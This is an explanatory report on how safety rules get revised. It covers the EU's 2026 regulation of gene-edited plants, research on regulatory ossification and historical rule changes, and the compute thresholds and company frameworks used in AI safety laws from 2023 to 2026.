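The member states asked the European Commission in 2019 to study the problem. The Commission concluded in its 2021 study that the GMO laws were "not fit for the purpose" of regulating some edited plants, and proposed a new law in July 2023. The European Parliament took a position in 2024, but governments were divided, particularly over patents. Negotiators reached an agreement in December 2025.

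A law of this kind needs support from governments representing at least 65% of the EU population. Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* reports that the 18 supporting countries represented about 66%. If almost any of the larger supporters had changed sides, the old rules would have stayed in place. The Council, which represents the governments, formally adopted its position on 21 April 2026. Parliament approved it without amendment on 17 June, completing the process, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026).

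According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will start to apply on 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the ruling. Until then, edited plants remain subject to the old rules.

### The tests for category 1

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool, which includes the plant's own species and any others it can be crossed with, even if the cross requires advanced methods. The finished plant must contain no DNA from outside that pool.

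A category 1 plant is one that lawmakers regard as equivalent to a conventional plant. It has to stay within these limits:

| Type of change | Limit for category 1 |
|---|---|
| Replacing or inserting nucleotides by targeted mutagenesis | 20 nucleotides per change |
| Deleting nucleotides by targeted mutagenesis | No limit on size |
| Targeted changes in one protein-coding sequence | Three |
| Inserting a continuous piece of DNA from the breeders' gene pool | No limit on size, but it must not interrupt one of the plant's genes unless the result already occurs in the gene pool |
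| All changes together | 20 per monoploid genome |

A monoploid genome is one basic set of a plant's chromosomes. Many plants have two sets, while bread wheat has six. The preamble makes the limit proportional to the number of sets, which suggests a maximum of 40 changes for a plant with two and 120 for bread wheat. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) and other news reports simplify this to 20 changes per plant.

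A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance cannot qualify for category 1, however small the change. All plants under the regulation that are not in category 1 fall into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and a GMO label, although officials can adjust the data they ask for. Member states may ban farmers from growing them.

Anyone seeking category 1 status must apply before running a field trial or selling the product. For a product going straight to market, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has 30 working days to check whether it meets the criteria, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision. Officials check the number and type of genetic changes but do not assess the plant's risks.

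### Are similar changes equally safe?

Editing tools sometimes cut DNA at places that resemble the target. Critics want every edited plant tested because of these off-target changes. EFSA concluded in 2020 that the changes were fewer than the mutations from conventional breeding and of the same types. If unknown changes alone justified a risk assessment, the need to assess irradiated seed would be more urgent.

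ANSES, the French food safety agency, objected in 2023 that the Commission had not properly justified its proposed limits and that the size and number of changes did not determine their biological effects. EFSA replied in 2024 that the permitted types and numbers of changes already occur through natural mutation or random mutagenesis, so it was reasonable to expect similar risks.

EFSA is right about the number of natural mutations. Thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study, gains about seven new mutations per billion nucleotides in each generation. If bread wheat mutates at the same rate, a plant inherits more than 100 new mutations from each parent. But these mutations occur at random and mostly outside genes, while a breeder aims every edit at a functional part of the genome.

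The argument that genetic changes could occur naturally is weaker for a combination of changes than for each change separately. In 2018, for example, researchers in Spain reported a low-gluten wheat line with mutations in up to 35 of 45 genes for a group of gluten proteins that trigger coeliac disease. Each mutation could occur naturally, but breeders could hardly expect to find all of them in one plant. The line would have been in category 2 under the Commission's original limit of 20 changes per plant, but it could probably qualify for category 1 under the final limit. There is no obvious reason to think the wheat is dangerous, and a separate EU law on novel foods requires an assessment if a food's composition changes significantly.

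### Patents and labels

The new law leaves edited plants patentable. Proposals to restrict these patents failed, according to Shaw's *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation* (2026). Último Segundo reports that Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, accused lawmakers of putting the profits of a few biotechnology companies ahead of farmers' rights.

Small breeders have reason to worry about patents because they traditionally develop new varieties by crossing existing ones, and a patented gene in one parent may mean they need a licence. A company can also tell food regulators that its plant could have arisen naturally while telling the patent office that it is an invention. This is legally consistent because patent law also depends on how a plant was made. It excludes plants that come only from natural crossing and selection but allows patents on plants made by technical methods.

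Lawmakers responded mostly by requiring disclosure. Applicants for category 1 status must list the relevant patents they know of, and the Commission will publish the list. Mondaq's *Agritech Thymes* points out that nobody will verify the information and that the law does not define how hard an applicant must search. The Commission must also oversee a voluntary code of conduct on licensing and study the effects of patents a year after products reach the market. If it finds serious problems, it can propose binding rules, which Parliament and the governments would again have to approve.

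Bags of category 1 seed must carry the label "NGT-1", but food made from the crops needs no special label. Shoppers who want to avoid gene editing can buy organic food, because the law bans both categories from organic production, apart from unavoidable traces of category 1 plants. Laboratories cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one with identical DNA, so a food label would depend on records from seed to shop. Keeping those records would cost money but is possible, since organic and free-range labels already depend on them. The decision not to require a label therefore reflects a judgement that shoppers do not need to know, and people can reject that judgement even if they think the food is safe.

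### Process against product

The reform only partly shifts regulation from the process to the final plant, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes it as a move from one to the other. The method still determines whether a breeder has to apply for anything, and the plant's DNA and intended traits then determine its category.

| Plant | Rules after the 2018 ruling | Rules from July 2028 |
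|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trait from irradiated seed | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt |
| Same trait from one edited nucleotide | GMO | Category 1, exempt after verification |
| Herbicide tolerance from irradiated seed | Exempt | Exempt |
| Herbicide tolerance from one edited nucleotide | GMO | Category 2 |
| Gene from a species that cannot cross with the plant | GMO | GMO |

The rule on herbicide tolerance is the hardest to defend. According to the preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", but the regulation restricts only the edited ones. In 2015, the French associations had complained about conventional mutants with this trait.

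Two identical plants can fall into different categories depending on how they were bred. Offspring of category 1 plants stay in category 1 if the breeder uses only conventional crossing. A breeder could therefore cross two plants that each have the maximum number of edits and get category 1 offspring with more edits than the maximum. A plant given all the same edits directly would be in category 2.

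A purely product-based law would regulate plants by their new traits, regardless of the method used to produce them. Canada has regulated crops in roughly this way since the 1990s. This treats identical plants alike, but some conventional breeders have to go through a safety review, and officials have to decide when a trait is new enough to require one. A process-based rule is easier to apply because breeders know which method they used. It can also be a sensible precaution when a method is new and nobody knows what it will produce.

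That reason has weakened for small edits. After the vote, the German plant biologist Detlef Weigel told Último Segundo that there was no convincing scientific reason to treat a plant like a classic transgenic crop if it had no foreign DNA and only changes that could arise naturally. There is more dispute about whether the reason has also lapsed for transgenic crops. A 2010 Commission review of 25 years of EU-funded research concluded that GMOs were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The preamble to the 2026 law nevertheless states that there is no indication that the rules for transgenic plants need to change.

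### Could the new limits age too?

The limit of 20 could become outdated, and it changed once before the law was adopted. The Commission can amend the category 1 limits without a new law. It must first publish a review of the scientific literature and show both that the existing limits no longer match what occurs in nature or conventional breeding and that plants within the new limits would pose risks similar to those of conventional plants. Parliament or the Council can block the amendment within two months, or four if either asks for more time, and either can withdraw the Commission's power to amend the limits.

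Changing the category 1 limits is much easier than amending the 2001 directive, but the Commission's power to do so is narrow. Even if researchers showed that a 50-nucleotide insertion was perfectly safe, the Commission could not allow it in category 1 without evidence that such insertions occur in nature or conventional breeding. It can therefore update the limits as scientists learn how plants change, but less easily as they learn which changes are harmful.

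Other parts of the law are more likely to become outdated, as the word "mutagenesis" did. The Commission cannot change the list of excluded traits, extend the law to techniques outside its definitions, or add animals and microorganisms, which lawmakers left out because they considered the available knowledge more limited. Each of these changes would require new legislation, and the 2026 law exceeded the required population majority by only about one percentage point.

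Three to seven years after the first decision on a plant, the Commission must report on how the law is working. It must complete a fuller evaluation two to three years after that report. If the first decision comes in late 2028, the evaluation will be due between late 2033 and late 2038.

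## Research on why safety rules are hard to revise

The EU took eight years to replace the rule that its highest court had applied to gene editing. The table compares that case with the others, counting the years from the first strong evidence against each rule.

| Rule | Legal form | Trigger | Who could change it | Years from evidence to revision | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
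| Walking pace for motor vehicles in Britain | Statute | Any mechanical power | Parliament | 15 (1881–1896) | Imported cars and a hoped-for industry |
| Delaney Clause, pesticides | Statute, read strictly by courts | Cancer in a test animal | Congress and the president | 9 (1987–1996) | A ruling that threatened farmers' pesticides |
| Delaney Clause, additives and colours | Statute, read strictly by courts | Cancer in a test animal | Congress and the president | 39 so far (since 1987) | No change yet |
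| Reactor design requirements | Regulation | Any power reactor | NRC or Congress | 7 (2019–2026), for an optional alternative | An order from Congress |
| ALARA | Regulation | Any dose below the limit | NRC or Congress | Disputed | An executive order, with no final rule yet |
| 60-minute limit for twin-engine airliners | Regulation that allowed exceptions | Number of engines | FAA or Congress | About 10 (mid-1970s to 1985) | Boeing's 767 and engine records |
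| Overland supersonic ban | Regulation | Speed above Mach 1 | FAA or Congress | 23 so far (since 2003) | An executive order, with no final rule yet |
| EU rules on edited plants | Directive, read strictly by a court | Method of modification | Parliament and most governments, on a Commission proposal | 6 (2020–2026) | The 2018 ruling |

The starting dates are judgements, and other choices could add or remove a decade. For instance, the British count starts with Parkyns's light tricycle, and the supersonic count starts with the test of a reshaped fighter jet. The reactor count starts with Congress's order because no single study discredited the old requirements. ALARA has no figure because researchers have not produced strong evidence against the model behind it. Eight rows are too few to prove a general explanation, though they can provide evidence against one.

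### The number of bodies that must agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a change can happen. In his theory, change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart, but adding a player who already agrees with the others doesn't make it harder.

The number of players who must agree to a change does not alone explain these cases. The FAA could have changed both aviation rules by itself, but it relaxed one after about ten years and has kept the other for at least 23. The EU needed the agreement of its Parliament and most of its governments, yet it acted sooner than the FAA did on either rule.

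Whether a safety rule gets revised depends more on what the affected groups want than on which bodies must approve the change. The 1996 compromise on pesticides passed easily because it offered something to both farmers and consumer groups. Nobody has found a similar compromise for food additives, even though the same bodies would have to approve it.

A revision can fail even when the agency needs nobody's consent to make it. The Atomic Energy Commission rewrote its licensing procedures in 1972 to make them more efficient, but *Informal Rulemaking* (Bain, 1978) reported that delays had increased since then.

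Revisions usually began when a new product, a court ruling or an order from higher officials made the old rule a problem for someone with influence, and evidence alone rarely prompted one. Three of the American rules are under revision because of two executive orders that President Trump signed in 2025. Such orders can start a revision quickly, but a later president can withdraw them just as quickly.

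### Blame for visible harm

Old rules may also stay in place because officials especially fear blame for visible harm. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

There is good evidence that visible harm produces new rules. Herder (2024), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, describes how drug disasters, such as thalidomide in the 1960s, have created the political will for stricter laws. In 1968 an explosion killed 78 coal miners at Farmington, West Virginia, and Congress passed a mine safety law the next year. The federal Bureau of Mines had usually proposed three or four rules a year, but it proposed 11 in 1970 and 21 in 1971 (Yackee and Yackee 2012, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*).

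It is harder to show that officials neglect lost benefits. In *Health Care Regulation*, the libertarian Cato Institute accuses the FDA of doing so. For years the agency required a prescription for antihistamines that don't cause drowsiness, while pharmacies sold ones that do without a prescription. Cato thinks this policy probably caused fatal crashes, which is plausible, but the example alone can't show how many.

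Other critics think the FDA is too permissive. *The Fall of FDA Review* (Aaron, 2023) cites work that links failures of FDA review to the opioid crisis, e-cigarettes and trans fats. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its outside experts and after patient groups campaigned for it. Organised patients can therefore draw attention to the benefits lost when a drug is withheld.

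The FDA and the EPA both tried to permit trivial cancer risks under the Delaney Clause, and courts stopped them, so fear of blame does not explain the clause's survival. Nor does it explain the NRC's behavior well. An agency that mainly feared blame would have accepted its staff's advice to lower the dose limit for workers, but the commissioners refused in 2012. The NRC's reluctance to either tighten or loosen its rules looks more like ordinary inertia.

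### Companies that have already paid

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Companies that already comply may therefore defend an old rule.

The aviation case best supports Stigler's explanation, since manufacturers tended to favour rules that burdened their rivals' aircraft. But in most of the other cases, the regulated companies wanted looser rules. Cosmetics makers defended the FDA's exception for trivial risks, and the nuclear industry supports dropping ALARA. Private lobbying may have left no record, so this evidence does not rule out his explanation.

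A lack of companies seeking change seems to have mattered more than opposition from existing ones. Boeing had an aircraft ready to sell when it asked the FAA to relax the twin-engine rule. No manufacturer had a quiet supersonic airliner, so none had much reason to spend money fighting the ban on supersonic flight over land.

### Courts

Strict readings of the law stopped agencies from using the shortcuts they had tried under the Delaney Clause, and brought gene editing under the EU's GMO rules. But they also helped produce new laws. Congress exempted pesticides four years after the *Les* ruling, which had threatened products that many farmers used. The 1987 ruling on cosmetic dyes inconvenienced far fewer people, and Congress let it stand. A strict reading therefore seems to prevent officials from making small adjustments, but if it hurts enough people, it also makes legislators more likely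 to make a larger change.

Courts can also make revision harder by demanding better reasons from agencies. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's ban on asbestos products, partly because it disagreed with the agency's cost-benefit analysis. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, notes that the EPA banned no substances under the same section of the law over the next ten years.

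### Has American rulemaking ossified?

McGarity (1992) made the best-known general argument about such demands in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He argued that since the mid-1970s courts, presidents and Congress had made issuing regulations so burdensome that agencies delayed rules, abandoned them, never started them or used less open methods. He borrowed the word "ossification", which means turning to bone, from Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA.

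McGarity mainly blamed the "hard look" doctrine, under which judges require an agency to explain its decision in detail, justify any change from past policy and consider alternatives. An agency that expects a lawsuit has to prepare a large record in advance. The same requirements apply to repeals, so they probably make old rules harder to remove.

Yackee and Yackee tested the claim on the Interior Department, which manages public lands and wildlife. They collected every rule it had proposed for public comment from 1950 to 1990, which gave them 2,718 final rules, and compared the years before and after the supposed hardening.

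| Measure | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Completed within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Completed within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Average length of a final National Park Service rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. Rules took longer, but only 17 in the whole sample took as long as the five years that McGarity had suggested an average rule might need. Yackee and Yackee suggest that some of the extra time was useful. In 1959 the Park Service could deal with all public comments in a sentence, whereas the response to comments on a 1986 rule about signs in a Washington park ran to nearly 6,000 words.

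Their other work supports the same conclusion. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) examined federal agencies from 1983 to 2006 and even found signs that procedural requirements can speed rules up. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) draws on a survey of 1,460 state agency leaders and concludes that state agencies still issue numerous rules. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

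Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the thesis concerns only controversial, high-stakes rules. The White House classes about 100 rules a year as economically significant, so a study that also includes thousands of routine rules can miss delays in the significant ones. He also objected that Yackee and Yackee measured time only from the publication of the proposed rule. In a study of 90 EPA rules, the agency spent an average of four years on each rule before publishing the proposal and a year and a half afterward.

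Both objections are sound, and Yackee and Yackee had acknowledged the missing years. They also could not count rules that officials never proposed for fear of losing in court. But Pierce went too far when he used the EPA's ratio to suggest that most of the Interior rules had really taken six to eight years. The EPA study covered limits on toxic air pollution, which need much more technical work than a rule about park signs. Pierce admitted that nobody had systematically measured how long the most important rules take.

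Pierce's example of faster rulemaking is the board of inspectors that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. Courts could not review the board's decisions, and Pierce says it took the necessary measures within five years. But courts also could not have corrected any mistakes it made.

The dispute over ossification is partly political. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification* argues that the burdens on rulemaking stop agencies from protecting people, while the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counters that ossification is hardly a government-wide problem.

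The rules in the table above are the controversial kind that Pierce had in mind, so the Interior Department's averages are a poor guide to them. Procedure probably explains part of the NRC's long delays over licensing and radiation, but it cannot explain the FAA's delay over twin-engine flights, because the FAA eventually acted through guidance.

### What outdated rules might cost

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) used published estimates to calculate the net cost per year of life saved for 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death in the United States.

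| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. In a 1996 follow-up covering 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham, who led the research, estimated that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures. Graham described the existing pattern of spending as "statistical murder", and politicians and commentators took this as a judgment on regulation.

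Heinzerling showed that the figures cannot support that verdict. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up, the EPA had put only 11 into effect. It had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79, often because they cost too much, and a court had overturned the asbestos bans. Money that was not being spent on these measures could not be redirected to save lives elsewhere. Tengs told the Senate that the follow-up had counted only 20 of its 185 measures as not in use at all. By Heinzerling's calculation, the follow-up must therefore have treated at least 59 environmental measures as partly or fully in use when no agency had required them.

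The follow-up also listed some measures several times with different costs. In the 1995 data, estimates for controlling arsenic from glass factories included both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. The studies left out damage to wildlife and nonfatal illnesses. They also discounted future years of life by 5% for each year of delay, which makes cancer prevention look expensive because cancers often appear decades after exposure.

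If a rule gives someone 15 extra years of life starting 30 years from now, discounting at 5% a year reduces those years to about two and a half, which makes the rule look six times as expensive. But the median cost per year of life saved is almost 150 times as high for toxic substances as for medicine. Some of that gap is therefore probably real, although its size is unreliable because the data include rejected proposals.

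In a summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank, Tengs described a radiation rule for plants that process phosphorus. The controls cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade, or at least $28 million per life. She put the cost at $5.4 million per year of life saved, which works out to only about five more years for each person. Even if each person gained twenty years, the cost would be $1.4 million per year of life, still many times the median for medical care.

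Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, argued that the research showed how moving money to more cost-effective measures would save lives. Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002) argued that nothing in the research supported the charge of murder by regulation. Both claims can be true, because less than 2% of the extra lives saved in the follow-up came from moving money among the EPA's programmes, and over half came from medicine.

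None of this measures the cost of outdated rules. A rule can be expensive from the day it takes effect, and obeying an outdated rule can cost little, as is probably true of the ban on six kilograms of mint flavouring a year. An estimate would have to compare a rule's costs and benefits when the government adopted it with those after the reasons for it had changed, and the 1995 study does not include that comparison.

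### The selection problem

All the rules in the table are well known because people later argued that they were too strict or badly designed. Their histories can therefore suggest how a rule gets stuck, but not how often strict rules go wrong. If governments adopted 1,000 strict safety rules and 10 became notorious for outliving their reasons, the histories of those 10 would be the same whether the other 990 were wise or useless.

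Strict decisions that prevent harm also leave less to write about. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because she wanted better evidence of its safety. People know what her caution prevented only because other countries had allowed the drug, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and most strict rules have no such comparison.

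Some of these histories also include rules that were too lenient, such as the 1936 American radiation limit and the 1930 British law that left cars with no general speed limit.

A fairer test would take every safety rule a government adopted in one year, such as 1970, and trace what happened to each. Yackee and Yackee collected their rules in roughly this way, but they measured how quickly officials finished them, not whether the rules were good. Nobody seems to have run such a test for safety rules in general.

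### When looser oversight came before harm

Evidence from disasters that follow deregulation can show how relaxing a rule fails, but it has the opposite selection problem, because investigators rarely study cases where relaxing a rule went well.

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed local requirements with a national performance-based code and let private certifiers compete with councils to approve buildings. Walls had to keep water out, but builders could choose how. Later in the decade the regulator also accepted untreated pine for wall frames. Many new houses had smooth plaster-like cladding and little roof overhang, and when water got in, the frames rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

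The case shows that a performance-based rule can fail when inspectors cannot measure the result in time. A wall that will leak in five years may look sound at inspection. The new code's share of the damage is unclear from this case, because poor workmanship and fashionable designs also contributed, and councils themselves approved many of the leaking houses.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is a case of delegated oversight. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

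American law lets the FAA delegate approval of parts of a design to the manufacturer's employees, and the agency had delegated much of this work on the 737 MAX. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety concerns. Congress had expanded delegation weeks before the first crash, and it tightened the rules for delegation in December 2020.

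The MAX case shows that delegation can leave a regulator without the facts it needs to judge a design. It is weaker evidence against delegation in general, because the FAA had relied on company employees for decades while American flying became much safer. Deception also played a part. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and they might have misled a stricter regulator too.

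An old standard also contributed. The FAA approved the MAX as a variant of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, which let Boeing avoid part of a newer requirement on how cockpits alert crews to faults. In both crashes, the pilots faced several confusing warnings at once.

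## How revisable AI safety rules are, 2023 to 2026

Governments have been writing safety rules for the most capable AI models only since 2023, so none has had time to outlive its rationale as the Delaney Clause did. Most of the rules rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that triggers legal requirements. Lawmakers set the threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Better training methods can make a threshold outdated within a few years, and the rules differ in who could then correct it.

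| Rule | Trigger | Legal form | Who can change the trigger | Built-in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | EU legislation | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Commission must update the number "when necessary" |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | State statute | Legislature and governor | Yearly assessment by a state department |
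| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | State statute | Legislature and governor | Yearly report by a state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | State statute | Legislature and governor | Yearly agency report from January 2029 |
| Company safety frameworks | Capabilities the company chooses | Voluntary commitment | The company | Yearly, where state law requires it |

### The EU's presumption

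*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act allows exceptions to its presumption in both directions. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting one, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

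The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under the full wording on ai-act-law.eu, it is to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, calls this a statutory duty, though the Commission decides when a change is necessary. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The Commission does not appear to have used this power by December 2026.

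### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the legislatures can change these numbers.

California considered a more flexible arrangement. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft of SB 53 that would have let the state's attorney general update the threshold starting in 2027, which it calls "a ton of power". Under the final law, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the Department of Technology instead makes a yearly assessment and can recommend a new definition, which the legislature can ignore.

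The lawmakers expected the definition to become outdated. In the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* similarly requires a state agency to report every year, from January 2029, on safety incidents and any "recommended updates to this Act".

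New York's original bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, but the legislature replaced that test in 2026, before the law took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". Uniformity helps companies, but it could also make the 10^26 threshold harder to change. A state that lowered its threshold alone would break that uniformity, so legislators may leave 10^26 in place even after most specialists think it is wrong.

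### Company safety frameworks

A company's safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Such a framework is closer to a risk-based rule than a compute threshold is, but the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped the promise when it revised its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

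State laws are making such frameworks partly binding. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. A company can still loosen its own rules, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a framework designed to match the three state laws.

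Because the companies write the tests, the tests can improve without a change to Illinois's statute. They can also get worse, since the yearly audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough.

### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold is a process-based trigger, like the EU's test for edited plants, because it depends on how a developer made a model rather than on what the model can do. The relationship between compute and capability changes as training methods improve.

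Suppose that a developer in 2023 needed 10^25 FLOP to give a model some dangerous capability, and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year. Three years later a developer would need

10^25 / 3^3 = 10^25 / 27 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

The new model could do the same harm as the old one, but its developer would have used about 4% of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption and 0.4% of the threshold in the state laws. At the same rate, the computation needed would fall about sixteenfold between the signing of the Illinois law in July 2026 and the agency's first report in January 2029.

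Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The true rate is not well known, and their 95% confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months.

| Halving time | Improvement per year | FLOP needed after three years, starting from 10^25 |
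|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 7 × 10^22 |

After three years, the fastest and slowest rates give results that differ by a factor of about 25. A law that lowered its threshold on a fixed schedule could therefore soon set it far too high or too low.

The estimates also measure how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the algorithmic improvement appears only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, a small developer would find it harder to match an old frontier model than the table suggests.

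A second problem is that the Illinois definition leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions. It counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Since late 2024, developers have greatly improved results by letting models reason for longer before answering. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that a developer could sometimes cut training computation about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more computation on each answer.

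In that case, a developer could replace a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP with one of 2 × 10^25 and stay outside all three state laws. This would be expensive for a service with millions of users, but much cheaper for someone who needed only a few answers, such as a person trying to design a weapon.

A fixed threshold can miss dangerous small models. It can also become too strict, covering fairly harmless large models as companies keep spending more on training. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, only one or two known models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation, had counted more than 30. Some of these were no longer close to the best models available, yet their developers had to meet the EU's extra duties or contest the presumption.

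### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. They argue that tests of what a model can do should then determine the precautions. A threshold spares most companies any paperwork, and a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, while an outsider can roughly check it. The AI Act's preamble similarly notes that developers know in advance when they will cross the line because they have to reserve computing power well ahead of time.

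Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a fixed compute threshold is likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The first developer to reach a new capability usually needs a lot of computation, so a threshold will probably cover that model and give regulators a chance to study it. The threshold works much less well for later models that reach the same capability with less computation. By then, regulators may know whether the capability is dangerous, but that helps only if the law lets them act on that knowledge. The EU's law does, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, while Illinois would have to amend its definition.

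### What has changed since 2023

The early record includes both looser and stricter rules.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 executive order on AI | Looser |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Stricter |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser |
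| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act | Looser |
| July 2026 | Illinois requires outside audits from 2028 | Stricter |
| July 2026 | EU postpones its high-risk duties and adds new bans | Both |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This threshold was provisional, and the order directed the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions for reporting regularly. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the update clause had any effect.

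The training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted the 2023 executive order that introduced it. California, New York and Illinois all adopted it, and a failed bill in Utah and the main proposal in Congress also used it. In 2023 the threshold was higher than the compute used to train any known model, so it covered only future models, and it did not measure how dangerous they would be. Its survival may be the best early sign of entrenchment in AI law, although legislators may have copied the number because companies already knew it.

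The EU's high-risk duties cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The first of these were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay only eight months earlier, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The law also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

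Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending never took effect. The state postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a version based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

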